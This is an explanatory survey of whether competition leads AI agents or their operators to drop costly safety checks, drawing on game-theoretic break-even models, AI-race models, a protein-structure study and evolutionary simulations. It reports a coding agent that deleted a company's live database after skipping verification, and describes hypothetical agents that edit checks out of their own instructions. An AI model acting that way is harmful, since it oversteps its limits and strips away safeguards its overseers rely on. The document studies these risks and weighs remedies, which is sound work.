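# Do Competing AI Agents Skip Their Own Safety Checks?

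## What it means for competing agents to skip their own checks

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Most current agents consist of a large language model inside a program that runs it in a loop of planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, treats this loop as what separates an agent from a single prompt and reply. Firms use agents to write code, process insurance claims and reprice goods, and increasingly to buy things. An agent can often check whether an action is a mistake before taking it, by running a test or looking something up. Checking takes time or money, and when several agents are after the same reward, one that skips the check may get there first. Evidence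 on whether competition does lead agents, or the people who run them, to drop such checks is scattered across several fields.

Suppose two purchasing agents work for competing resellers of used electronics. A seller unknown to both lists forty laptops for $4,000, and the lot would resell for about $9,000. One agent first looks the seller up in a company register and a database of past disputes, which takes twenty seconds. The other buys without checking. If the seller is honest, the careful agent finishes its lookup and finds the lot gone. If the laptops don't exist, the hasty agent's reseller loses $4,000 and the careful agent's reseller loses nothing. If the laptops are stolen, part of the damage falls on their rightful owner, who had no say in whether anyone checked the seller. This is external harm, which is damage from a faulty action that falls on someone other than whoever skipped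 the check.

The case is invented but ordinary. AI companies are rolling out agents that shop for consumers, though some retailers, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Bad offers are also a practical concern. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports on 6,156 shopping trips by nine models. Researchers have also started to build such lookups into simulated markets. In *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a buyer agent can consult each merchant's reputation before choosing an offer. *Paying to Know* (2026) sketches a market in which the buyer agent pays small sums for verified facts about a product, one query at a time, and must decide when to stop. Competition could lead agents to skip optional checks like these because they cost money.

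### Checks, and what they cost

A safety check is a step that an agent or its operator can take, before an action or a change to the agent, to find out whether that action or change is faulty or harmful. Examples include tests, simulations, spending limits and seller lookups. *VReAct* (2026) points out that researchers use the related term "verification" loosely, for anything from self-critique to formal proof. The paper reserves the term for arrangements that meet stricter conditions, including that a component separate from the one that produced the work gives the verdict and that the controlling program enforces it. By that standard, an agent that rereads its own plan has not verified it. The looser definition suits the question of competition better, because an agent in a hurry could skip rereading its plan as easily as it could skip looking up a seller.

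Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, studies a narrow, low-overhead kind of check, in which a fixed program inspects an action before it takes effect and either admits or refuses it. Suppose a coding agent issues the edit "replace lines 40–52" after someone has inserted a line near the top of the file. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and the tool reports success. Althoubi calls this a silent failure. In a clean failure, the edit does not apply and the agent learns that it has to try again. Checking actions first turns silent failures into clean ones, but it also refuses some valid actions. The check does not judge whether the edit was a good idea, while the slower seller lookup does judge something like that.

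Skipping a check means acting without one that was available. An agent that runs the lookup, gets a bad report and buys anyway has overridden the check, which is a different fault and leaves a different record. Reid and colleagues describe a less clear case, in which a hypothetical procurement agent has authority to spend $20,000 and its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent read its limit only once, at the start, and closes the deal above the new limit. Because it could have checked again before committing, this counts as a skipped check, even though it wasn't racing a competitor.

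How much a check costs varies over many orders of magnitude. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) puts a rule written as ordinary code at microseconds per check, and a second language model acting as judge at seconds, plus the fee for the tokens it processes. Althoubi's program takes a median of about 2.5 milliseconds for a shell command. Human review takes far longer; Reid and colleagues recommend it for consequential actions and say outright that it costs speed and scalability. So competition does not bear on all checks alike. A rival with a lead of half a second is no reason to drop a check that takes a few microseconds. It may well be a reason to drop a model judge, a simulation or a person. (In trading, where firms fight over much smaller intervals, even the fast ones matter.)

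### Rivals and delay

Latency is the delay between receiving information and acting on it. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, write down why it matters for an agent in a changing environment. In an ordinary task the reward depends on the action alone. In theirs it is

r = Σ R( a(t+Δ) | E(t+Δ) )

where Δ is the time the agent spends deciding, a(t+Δ) is the action that comes out at the end of it, and E(t+Δ) is the state of the world by then. The sum runs over the agent's decisions. An order for the laptops is worth $5,000 in a world where the lot is still for sale and nothing in a world where it has gone, even if the order itself is identical.

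In pre-emption, a rival causes that change by taking an opportunity while the agent is still checking. Pre-emption can be partial. The simulated stock exchange that Kang and colleagues built ranks agents by response time and gives the faster ones better prices, so a slow agent still trades, but on worse terms. However, their agents gain speed by running on smaller or more heavily compressed models, and have no separate check to skip. They show the general speed-accuracy trade-off, in which faster decisions rest on less information and are wrong more often. An agent can give up accuracy for speed by skipping a check or by thinking less, and response times alone don't show which it did.

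Competitive pressure is a loss of reward caused by a rival acting sooner or scoring higher. The laptop example shows the effect of a rival acting sooner. Scores matter when, for example, a client renews the contract of whichever agent posted the higher profit last quarter. This puts pressure on both agents even if they never bid for the same lot.

The pressure on agents to skip checks depends a good deal on the marketplace's rules. The RealReal, a resale site for luxury goods, lets a shopper reserve an item for twenty minutes, which could give a buyer time to look up the seller. But the same rule can shut other buyers out. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* describes a test by The Verge in which a shopping agent kept renewing its holds on ten one-of-a-kind items without buying any.

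### Four ways a check disappears

A check that used to stand between an agent and its action can go missing by four routes.

- The agent skips it in the moment. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small software company, and afterwards produced the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying", which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes.
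- Training or selection favours agents that skip. A reseller tries twenty variants of its purchasing agent, keeps the most profitable each month, and in a run of months without fraud ends up with variants that never look sellers up.
- The operator removes it. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, a programming agent, start in a mode that bypasses its requests for permission, by the count in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).
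- The agent edits it out of itself. An agent with write access to its own instructions deletes the line that calls the seller lookup, and every later run goes without.

Neither of the two real examples involves a rival. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a problem with its login credentials. Its confession is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not that was the cause. The cloud provider's system also lacked a check, according to the founder, Jer Crane, who said it carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. In the Claude Code example, the motive appears to be convenience, since the prompts interrupt people. Anthropic has since replaced the prompts with an automated reviewer as the default for most individual and team plans, which should not count as removing a check.

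Selection means any process that copies or keeps the better-performing agents or strategies, whether through evolution, training or survival in a market. Reid and colleagues list something close to it among their risk factors, which they call "adaptation pressures". Over repeated interactions, outcomes favour strategies that outcompete peers, whether or not the people behind the agents would condone them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), an experiment of this type, trained language models to win in simulated sales, elections and social media, then probed them for misaligned behaviour, though not for dropped checks. This route is awkward to study because the agent that survives may never have had the habit of checking, so no single run need contain a decision to skip a check.

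Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own code, weights, memory, tools or workflow. It matters here because a careful agent would test such a change before adopting it, and because the change can alter the agent's checks on everything it does afterward.

Each route leaves evidence in a different place. Someone reading the log of a run can see that an agent skipped a check in the moment, but only if they know the check was available. An operator's removal of a check appears in the settings, and an agent's own edit appears in the history of its files. Selection is visible only when someone compares successive generations of agents. The routes can also overlap. An operator who scores agents on profit alone and retrains them on that score creates conditions in which checks may disappear, even without removing any directly.

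### Neighbouring questions

Research on whether agents can spot a lying partner is mostly not relevant to whether they skip their own checks. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which gives it false reports at a fixed rate. The experiment measures whether the agent notices contradictions and adjusts. It does not include a check that the agent could run or skip, and the fault is in the partner's conduct, whereas a safety check looks for a fault in the agent's own next action. The seller lookup also concerns someone else's honesty, but it counts as a check on the agent's action because its result decides whether the agent's payment goes out. The agent's rival in that example is the other buyer, who may be honest.

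Deadlines are more likely to be confused with competition. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) sorts the pressures on agents into resource scarcity, environmental friction (tools that fail, rules that do not fit the situation) and social inducement, such as a user who pleads or insists. Scarcity includes time limits and step budgets too tight for every required verification, so the agent must either fail the task or skip a check. None of the categories includes rivals. Within a single run, a deadline and a rival might look much alike, since both give the agent a reason to hurry. But a deadline is usually known, and an agent loses nothing by running a check that finishes before it. A rival may act at any moment, and its timing depends on what its own operator has decided about checks. If both resellers drop the lookup, their relative positions stay roughly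 the same, but fraud increases. An operator can extend a deadline that is too tight, but slowing a rival down takes an agreement or a rule.

A profit target, like a deadline, may lead an agent to cut corners even when it has no competitor. Scarce resources are a less clear case. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, where each job accepted from one agent left less for the others. That is close to pre-emption, but Anthropic doesn't describe any check the agents could have run before submitting jobs.

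### What a decisive test needs

A test could settle the question by running the same agent on the same task with and without a rival. The agent would be free to use or skip a check, using it would take time or money that counted towards the result, and the experimenters would record each use.

Each condition rules out a different mistake. Comparing agents from competitive industries with agents from less competitive ones would mix the effect of rivals with the effects of every other difference between the industries. An agent cannot skip a check that the surrounding program enforces, and it has little reason to skip one that takes no time, money or other resources. The record must show the check itself, for instance the call to the seller database in the agent's log. Profits and losses are not a substitute, because an agent can skip the lookup and be lucky, or run it and still get cheated.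 The agent's own account is not a substitute either, for the reason given in the PocketOS case.

A stricter version would add a third arm with no rival, in which the lot vanishes at random moments, as often and as early as a rival would have taken it. Any difference between that arm and the one with a rival would be due to rivalry itself, and the rest of the effect to time pressure. It would also help to confirm first that the agent understands its situation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play a race between AI developers, tests whether they can recall the rules, track the state of the game and calculate payoffs before it interprets any choice as strategic. An agent that cannot work out how a delay affects its payoff may skip checks for reasons unrelated to competitors.

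Some recent experiments allow a comparison between agents working alone and agents competing, but do not include a check that the agents could skip. *MemeEconomy* (2026) puts the same models through an economic simulation alone and then against peers, and scores the ethics of their choices. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses profits and 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena, where typically four agents each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. The original version of that benchmark has a single agent, so results from the two can be compared. Adding an optional supplier check to either set-up, and logging whether agents use it, would come close to testing whether competing agents skip their own checks.

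The rest of the evidence falls short of the test in different ways. Game theory can be used to calculate the break-even point at which a rival makes a check unprofitable, but this involves no observation of agents. Evolutionary simulations and agents trained against rivals show selection, but in worlds so simple that the "check" is often a number in a payoff table. In race experiments, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people or language models make real choices against an opponent, but they choose between options labelled Safe and Unsafe, with no actual test to run. Agent benchmarks have concrete tasks and rules that an agent can be seen to break, but they generally apply deadlines or targets instead of rivals. Studies of simulated markets include rivals but seldom record the checks. Studies of self-modifying agents are relevant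 to the fourth route, but they usually involve one agent improving against a score. Automated trading, with its pre-trade risk checks, and blockchain software that can build on data before validating it provide years of evidence from competition for real money with real checks, which the laboratory work lacks. However, nobody could rerun the same day without the competitors, and in both fields the operator mostly decides whether to drop a check.

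## When a race makes a check unprofitable

An agent with a rival has a reason to skip a check when it expects to lose more from the rival taking the opportunity during the check than from the mistakes the check would catch. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate when this happens. It assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff, which real agents do only roughly, if at all.

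### The break-even rule

An opportunity is worth V to whoever takes it. With probability p it is faulty, in which case the taker gains nothing and loses L. A perfect check takes time t. Rivals arrive at random, at a total rate r, and the first to arrive takes the opportunity without checking. An agent that acts at once expects

(1 − p)V − pL

An agent that checks first never loses L, but it collects V only if the opportunity is sound and no rival has arrived in the meantime. The probability that none has arrived is e^(−rt), so this agent expects

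e^(−rt) (1 − p)V

Skipping the check therefore pays more when

1 − e^(−rt) > pL / ((1 − p)V)

The left side is the chance of pre-emption during the check. The right side is the expected loss from faults divided by the expected gain from sound opportunities.

If V = 100, p = 0.02, L = 1,000 and t = 1, and each rival adds 0.1 to the arrival rate, the break-even chance of pre-emption is 20 / 98, or 20.4%.

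| Rivals | Chance that one arrives during the check | Payoff from checking first | Payoff from acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98.0 | 78 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 88.7 | 78 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 80.2 | 78 |
| 3 | 25.9% | 72.6 | 78 |

The agent checks when it has one or two rivals but stops when it has three. Fairly small changes would make checking profitable again. With three rivals, it is profitable if the check takes less than 0.76 units of time, if the fault rate rises above about 2.5%, or if L exceeds 1,270. A check that catches only 80% of faults becomes unprofitable with just two rivals.

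A smaller risk of pre-emption makes the check unprofitable in the laptop purchase described earlier. That purchase offered a profit of $5,000 against a possible loss of $4,000. If one such seller in fifty is a fraud, the break-even chance of pre-emption is only 1.6%, so a purchasing agent with a 2% risk of losing the lot during its twenty-second lookup would make more on average by buying without checking. In a busy market, the lookup would be worthwhile only if it were very quick or fraud were much more common.

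In the first example, acting unchecked loses money on average once L exceeds 4,900, and no number of rivals can make it worthwhile.

### Two agents that both choose

The rule takes it for granted that rivals skip the check. Suppose instead that two equally fast agents see the opportunity at the same moment and each decides whether to check. If both make the same choice they tie, and each has an even chance of getting the opportunity. If only one checks, the other gets there first. With the same numbers, and A's payoff listed first, the outcomes are:

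| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 49, 49 | 0, 78 |
| A skips | 78, 0 | 39, 39 |

A does better by skipping whatever B does, getting 78 instead of 49 if B checks and 39 instead of 0 if B skips. B faces the same choice, so both skip and each gets 39 instead of the 49 they would get if both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The verifier's dilemma in blockchain research is a related problem.

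If the rival checks, skipping yields 98 − 0.02L and checking yields 49, so skipping is better when L is below 2,450. If the rival skips, checking yields nothing and skipping yields half of 98 − 0.02L, which is positive when L is below 4,900. Skipping is therefore better whatever the rival does when L is below 2,450, and checking is better whatever the rival does when L is above 4,900. Between those values, each agent does best by copying the other, so both checking and both skipping are stable outcomes. At L = 3,000, for example, an agent should check only if it thinks the chance that its rival will check is above 63%. An agent in this range might therefore drop its checks because of a rumour that its rival has dropped its own.

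More competitors narrow the range in which mutual checking can hold. When n agents all check, each gets the opportunity only one time in n, so each gains more by skipping the check to get ahead. The lower threshold rises from 2,450 with two agents to 3,920 with five and 4,410 with ten, while the upper threshold stays at 4,900.

L includes only the loss that enters the agent's own payoff, so it is smaller when some of the harm falls on others. Suppose a faulty purchase does 5,000 of damage in total and the agent's operator bears a fifth of that. L is then 1,000, and the agent skips the check, as in the table, although the purchase is worth 98 − 100 = −2 once the harm to everyone is included. Mutual checking would become stable only if the operator bore at least 49% of the damage, and checking would be the better choice whatever the rival did only if the operator bore at least 98%. L can be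 zero even when the operator bears a loss, for example if the operator scores the agent on completed purchases and books fraud losses to another department.

### Races between developers

Economists and AI researchers have published more elaborate models of this kind, in which scientists or AI companies make choices that play out over months or years. Software agents deciding in seconds may face similar incentives, but the numbers in these models don't apply to them.

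*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When μ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

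When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is easy to derive. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε to the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as teams are added. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

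| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is riskier when teams know each other's capabilities. A runner-up who trails by Δ can then win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's. The leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, just far enough that undercutting it isn't worthwhile. A close race therefore forces the leader to cut safety, whereas a team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to. The effect of adding teams varies more than the table suggests. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

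*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms favour speed more and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

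The ceiling found earlier disappears if a fault costs both agents L, no matter which of them caused it. Against a rival that skips, checking now earns −pL and skipping earns 49 − pL. The expected loss cancels out of the comparison, so skipping is better however large L is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect" and derives from it that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss. In the two-agent game, mutual checking is still stable when L is above 2,450, but mutual skipping is now stable too. Most mistakes by software agents don't create a shared loss of this kind. A reseller that buys stolen laptops doesn't harm its competitor, for example. An agent that corrupts a database its rivals also rely on would be a closer match.

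Neglecting harm to others and wanting to win the prize are separate reasons to rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each matters. In its baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of this gap in risk. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the neglect of shared harm is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

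These percentages are not measurements, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the strength of the contest to make labs race at an assumed speed. The contest's share is whatever the other motives leave unexplained.

The two models also differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

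*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma altogether. It argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, because racers overrate the prize, underrate the dangers and make their opponents more likely to race. In the two-agent game, this would mean that V is lower and L higher than racers believe. The game itself can't settle this dispute about the payoffs.

### Deploy now or test first

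*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) has the model closest to an actual safety check. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can deploy its product immediately, or spend one period testing it and let the other take the larger share of the market. Deploying an untested product loses money on average in the first period, so with a perfect test the firms would earn the most in total if both waited.

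Whether the firms wait depends on the first mover's advantage. Suppose the products are equally likely to be both safe or both unsafe, liability for an unsafe product is 1.2 times one period's profit, and both periods have equal weight. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then imply that each firm deploys without testing, whatever its rival does, if the first mover would keep more than 70% of the market. Between 60% and 70%, a firm deploys early if it expects its rival to, and otherwise waits. Below 60%, both test. These three ranges correspond to those in the two-agent game, with market share in place of L.

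When tests are imperfect, competition can also lead to less early deployment than would maximise the two firms' joint profit. If their products are very similar, each firm learns a lot about its own by watching what happens to its rival's, so each may wait for the other to take the risk.

### Rushed protein structures

Evidence from real races is scarce, and the best of it comes from science. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model researchers who privately have an idea and decide how long to develop it before publishing, knowing that someone else may publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, also let researchers choose which projects to enter. Promising projects attract more researchers, which gives each of them more reason to hurry, so the most important work would be done least carefully.

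Hill and Stein tested this on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Each entry is scored on how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. They predicted each protein's importance from facts known before the work began. They found that researchers finished proteins at the 90th percentile of importance more than two months sooner than those at the 10th, at a quality 0.7 standard deviations lower.

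Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded structural-genomics scientists, whose job is to cover many proteins and who publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These scientists spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, while their competitors in universities and industry spent less time on them. The difference between the groups suggests that competition speeds up important projects by over four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. A direct comparison weakens this conclusion, because proteins known to have been in a race were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein attribute that result to a noisy measure, since scientists should respond to the races they fear, and many feared rivals never appear in the archive.

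Their survey experiment bears more directly on skipped checks. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival team was almost certainly working on it and others that almost certainly nobody else was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. The biologists also said which of six precautions they would take, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code, and a score based on their answers was 3.4% lower for those with a rival. The more substantial precautions, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, dropped by between 5% and 10%. So the biologists with a rival planned to save about a third of the time while skipping few of the listed checks. These were stated intentions, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a replication. A further survey brought the total to 8,237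 researchers across ten fields, with mostly similar results.

Much of the cost of rushing fell on other people. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that someone else had rushed.

However, the loser of a scientific race doesn't lose everything. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that come second receive 21% fewer citations. If a late agent in the break-even example also kept 79% of the value, it would take about 36 rivals, rather than three, to make the check unprofitable. A late agent keeps none of the value of a one-off lot of laptops, but it might keep some in a market with many similar lots.

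### When competition rewards checking

Liability is the most direct way to raise L. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists liability and sharing the prize among the measures that weaken a race. But an amount of liability that gets a lone firm to check can be too small when there are two. In the break-even example, an agent with no rivals checks at any L above zero, since it loses nothing by waiting. With one equally fast rival, L has to exceed 2,450 before mutual checking can hold. Choi and colleagues similarly conclude that competition can still make firms deploy too early even when liability aligns their joint interests with society's. They suggest also reducing the first mover's advantage, and regulating directly where that isn't possible.

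Reputation can have the same effect without a court. Suppose a client drops any purchasing agent that buys a faulty lot, and the agent's operator loses thirty future deals worth 49 each. That adds 1,470 to the original L of 1,000, just enough to make mutual checking stable. This works only if the client discovers the fault and can trace it to the agent. The loss is also much smaller for an operator that expects to leave the market soon or can return under another name.

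Buyers who can see whether an agent checks may also pay more for one that does. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that AI companies' commercial strategies can either increase or reduce their customers' demand for safety. How much this demand helps depends on the kind of race. A premium for verified goods doesn't help an agent that reaches the seller after the goods are sold. But if clients choose agents by their records, and those records include checks, an agent that skips checks scores lower, so competition encourages checking. If the records show only profit, competition encourages agents to skip checks, at least until doing so leads to losses.

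An agent may also have reason to be cautious because its rivals are careful. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies two players who compete to invest in the same risky project, each with some private evidence about it. Being first is a bad sign, because the other player may have held back after seeing discouraging evidence. To compensate, the players gather more evidence and invest later than they would if the evidence were public. A purchasing agent could reason similarly about a cheap lot that is still unsold after several competitors have had time to look at it. In the break-even example with three rivals, raising the estimated fault rate from 2% to just over 2.5% would make the check profitable again. The inference fails if those competitors buy without checking, because their failure to buy then gives no information about the seller.

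## Evolutionary models of costly checking

The break-even rule describes an agent that weighs the risk of pre-emption against the risk of a fault, but selection can remove a check even if no agent makes that comparison. If some agents check and others don't, and those that earn more are copied more, the less profitable habit becomes rarer with each round of copying.

Checking can disappear quickly in the two-agent game with payoffs of 49, 78 and 39. Suppose agents meet in random pairs, each has a fixed habit of checking or skipping, and each leaves copies in proportion to its earnings. If 99% check at the start, 90% still do after five rounds of copying, but only 44% do after nine and fewer than 1% after twelve. Average earnings fall from almost 49 to about 39.

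Selection can favor checking. If a fault costs the agent more than 4,900, checking spreads whatever share of agents check at the start. If a fault costs 3,000, checking takes over when more than 63% of agents already check, and dies out when fewer do. The same 63% threshold applies to an agent that reasons about its rival.

### Sampling from urns

*The Janus face of Darwinian competition* (Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig, 2015) simulates this process most directly. Its agents judge the value of an urn by drawing numbers from it, in a version of a task psychologists also give to people. An urn has a mean value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, but individual draws vary around that mean, so an agent that draws more often gets a better estimate. Each agent also has a reference urn whose value it already knows.

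In each round the agent takes one of three actions. If it stays, it keeps the reference urn and stops. If it continues, it draws another number from the unknown urn. If it selects, it claims the unknown urn. Its payoff is the mean value of the urn it ends up with. Drawing takes time but carries no other penalty, so an extra draw is a check that can hurt the agent only when it has a rival.

Hintze and colleagues set up three levels of competition. Under indirect competition, an agent samples alone and competes with others only through the number of copies it leaves. Under direct competition, two agents sample the same unknown urn, and the game ends as soon as one of them either takes it or decides to stay with its own reference urn. If the other agent is still sampling, it keeps its own reference urn. Under extreme competition, the unknown urn is the opponent's reference urn, and an agent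 that takes it swaps urns with the opponent.

The population had 1,024 agents. A short list of inherited numbers determined how likely each was to stay, continue or select, given how many draws it had made and how far their average lay from its reference urn. At every update, 1% of the agents gave way to copies of others, chosen in proportion to payoff, and copying sometimes altered the numbers slightly. Hintze and colleagues ran this for 500,000 updates, 100 times for each level of competition, and got these results:

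| Competition | What a slower agent gets | Draws before deciding | Average payoff | Best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | No rival to be slower than | Several, and more when draws scatter more | 3.12 | 3.33 |
| Direct | Its own reference urn | Fewer, with a moderate response to scatter | 3.01 | 3.125 |
| Extreme | The urn its rival rejected | One, whatever the scatter | 2.49 | 3.33 for the winner |

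Agents under extreme competition seem to have evolved to do no better than chance. Their average payoff of 2.49 is close to the 2.5 earned by choosing at random, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from games in which each evolved strategy played against itself. In the extreme game, the two players always end up with one urn each, so their average payoff is 2.5 however well they play. The number of draws is better evidence, because every game opened with a compulsory draw and these agents sampled as little as the rules allowed. They might have skipped the first draw too if they could. Hintze and colleagues also played the evolved strategies against randomly generated ones, and under extreme competition the evolved strategies chose no better than their opponents.

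Sampling persisted under direct competition because a slow agent had little to lose. If an agent holding an urn worth 3 is still drawing when its rival decides, in the direct game it keeps the 3 and misses only the chance of a 4. In the extreme game, a rival holding a 1 can take the 3 and leave the agent with the 1. An agent that decides too soon may swap a good urn for a worse one in both games, but only in the extreme game does the loss from being late always outweigh that risk.

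By this standard the laptop purchase is a case of direct competition. The reseller whose agent arrives late still has its $4,000. Rivalry alone therefore needn't drive checking down to the minimum, though whether the lookup survives also depends on the numbers in the break-even rule. Hintze and colleagues stress that the agents that drew once had evolved the best strategy for their environment, so a population can lose its checks even when selection is working properly.

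### Careful and fast agents in cycles

In several models from psychology, the agents' habits change their environment, whereas in the urn games the urns are just as good however many agents skip the extra draws. These models contrast automatic processing, which is fast and habitual, with controlled processing, which is slow and involves planning ahead. In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) compare automatic processing to compiled computer code, which runs fast but does a narrow job, and controlled processing to interpreted code, which is slower and more flexible. The careful agents' planning is only loosely like a safety check, because they plan how to use what they find and don't test actions for faults. In both cases, though, taking longer leads to a better decision but can let a faster rival act first.

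Tomlin and colleagues simulated agents that look for food. When a fast agent and a careful one find the same item, the fast one gets it, but the careful one makes better use of what it gets. Larger populations favoured fast agents because agents met rivals more often. In a version where well-fed populations grew, careful agents could spread first and enlarge the population. The extra competition then brought fast agents back.

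Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, reduced this to a few equations. If x is the share of careful agents, ρ the richness of the environment and β the fast agents' head start, the chances of getting an item in one time step are

fast: ρ(1 + βx)

careful: ρ(1 − β(1 − x))

Eating an amount z yields z / (a + z), so large meals are wasteful, especially when a is small. With a = 0.15, a fast agent that eats a whole item at once gets 0.87 from it. A careful agent that spreads the item over five time steps gets 2.86, so it can lose many items to faster rivals and still gain more overall.

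In a fixed environment, careful agents take over when items are scarce and the head start is small, and fast agents take over when items are plentiful and the head start is large. If items are plentiful and the head start is small, both types survive together. If items are scarce and the head start is large, whichever type is already common tends to win, much as with the 63% threshold. Toupo and colleagues found cycles only when they let the share of careful agents alter the environment after a long enough delay.

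Rand, Tomlin and colleagues (2017), in *Cyclical population dynamics of automatic versus controlled processing*, have the simplest version. Writing b for what an agent loses by being careless, the payoffs are

careful: 1 − c − w(1 − x)

fast: 1 − b

Here c is the fixed cost of care, and w is the extra cost that fast agents impose on careful ones, for example by getting to resources first. The loss b moves towards 1 − x, with a delay τ:

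db/dt = ((1 − x) − b) / τ

When careful agents are common, b shrinks for everyone, because careful agents produce things like better farming that make the world more forgiving.

The cycle starts with fast agents in a harsh world. Careless agents lose a lot there, so careful agents do better and spread. Their growing numbers gradually make the world safer, until the drawbacks of care outweigh its benefits. Fast agents then spread, benefiting from the safety that others created. With few careful agents left to maintain that safety, the world turns harsh again and average payoffs fall sharply.

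The delay matters because it makes the population overshoot. With c = 0.5 and w = 0.15, the two types earn the same when 41% of agents are careful. The population settles there if the environment responds quickly, but if it responds slowly, careful agents still have an advantage when they pass 41% and keep spreading. The population switches from a steady mix to permanent cycles at a delay of about 27.5 of the model's time units, according to the formula Rand and colleagues derive. If fast agents don't reduce careful agents' payoffs (w = 0), this version of the model never cycles.

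Rand and colleagues got similar cycles when they let each agent mix both kinds of processing and when they let the population grow and shrink. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (2020) shows that their model is a special case of a more general theory. None of this is evidence that such cycles occur in reality. The collapses of past societies that inspired the work could have had other causes, and Rand and colleagues call the evidence at best suggestive.

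A market for second-hand laptops could have the same feedback, though. If most purchasing agents look sellers up, fraud stops being profitable and the fraudsters leave. The lookup then catches almost nothing, agents that skip it earn more, and their operators copy them. Eventually there are enough unchecked purchases to make fraud profitable again. Pre-emption corresponds to w, since agents that skip the lookup can buy goods before those that check. On this account, a check is most at risk after a long quiet period, when its success has made it look useless. Whether the market would cycle depends on whether fraudsters or operators react faster. If fraudsters return within days and operators update their agents once a month, the model implies a steady mix of checked and unchecked purchases.

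The amount of care agents take also depends on how widely they interact. In *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020) placed agents on a ring and varied whether they met, imitated and shared an environment with their neighbours or with everyone. When fast agents harmed careful ones, almost any kind of global connection substantially reduced the average amount of care. Careful agents with careful neighbours lose less to fast rivals and keep more of the benefit of the safer surroundings they create. A single worldwide marketplace for AI agents that make purchases would remove that protection.

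### Bacteria that lose their DNA repair

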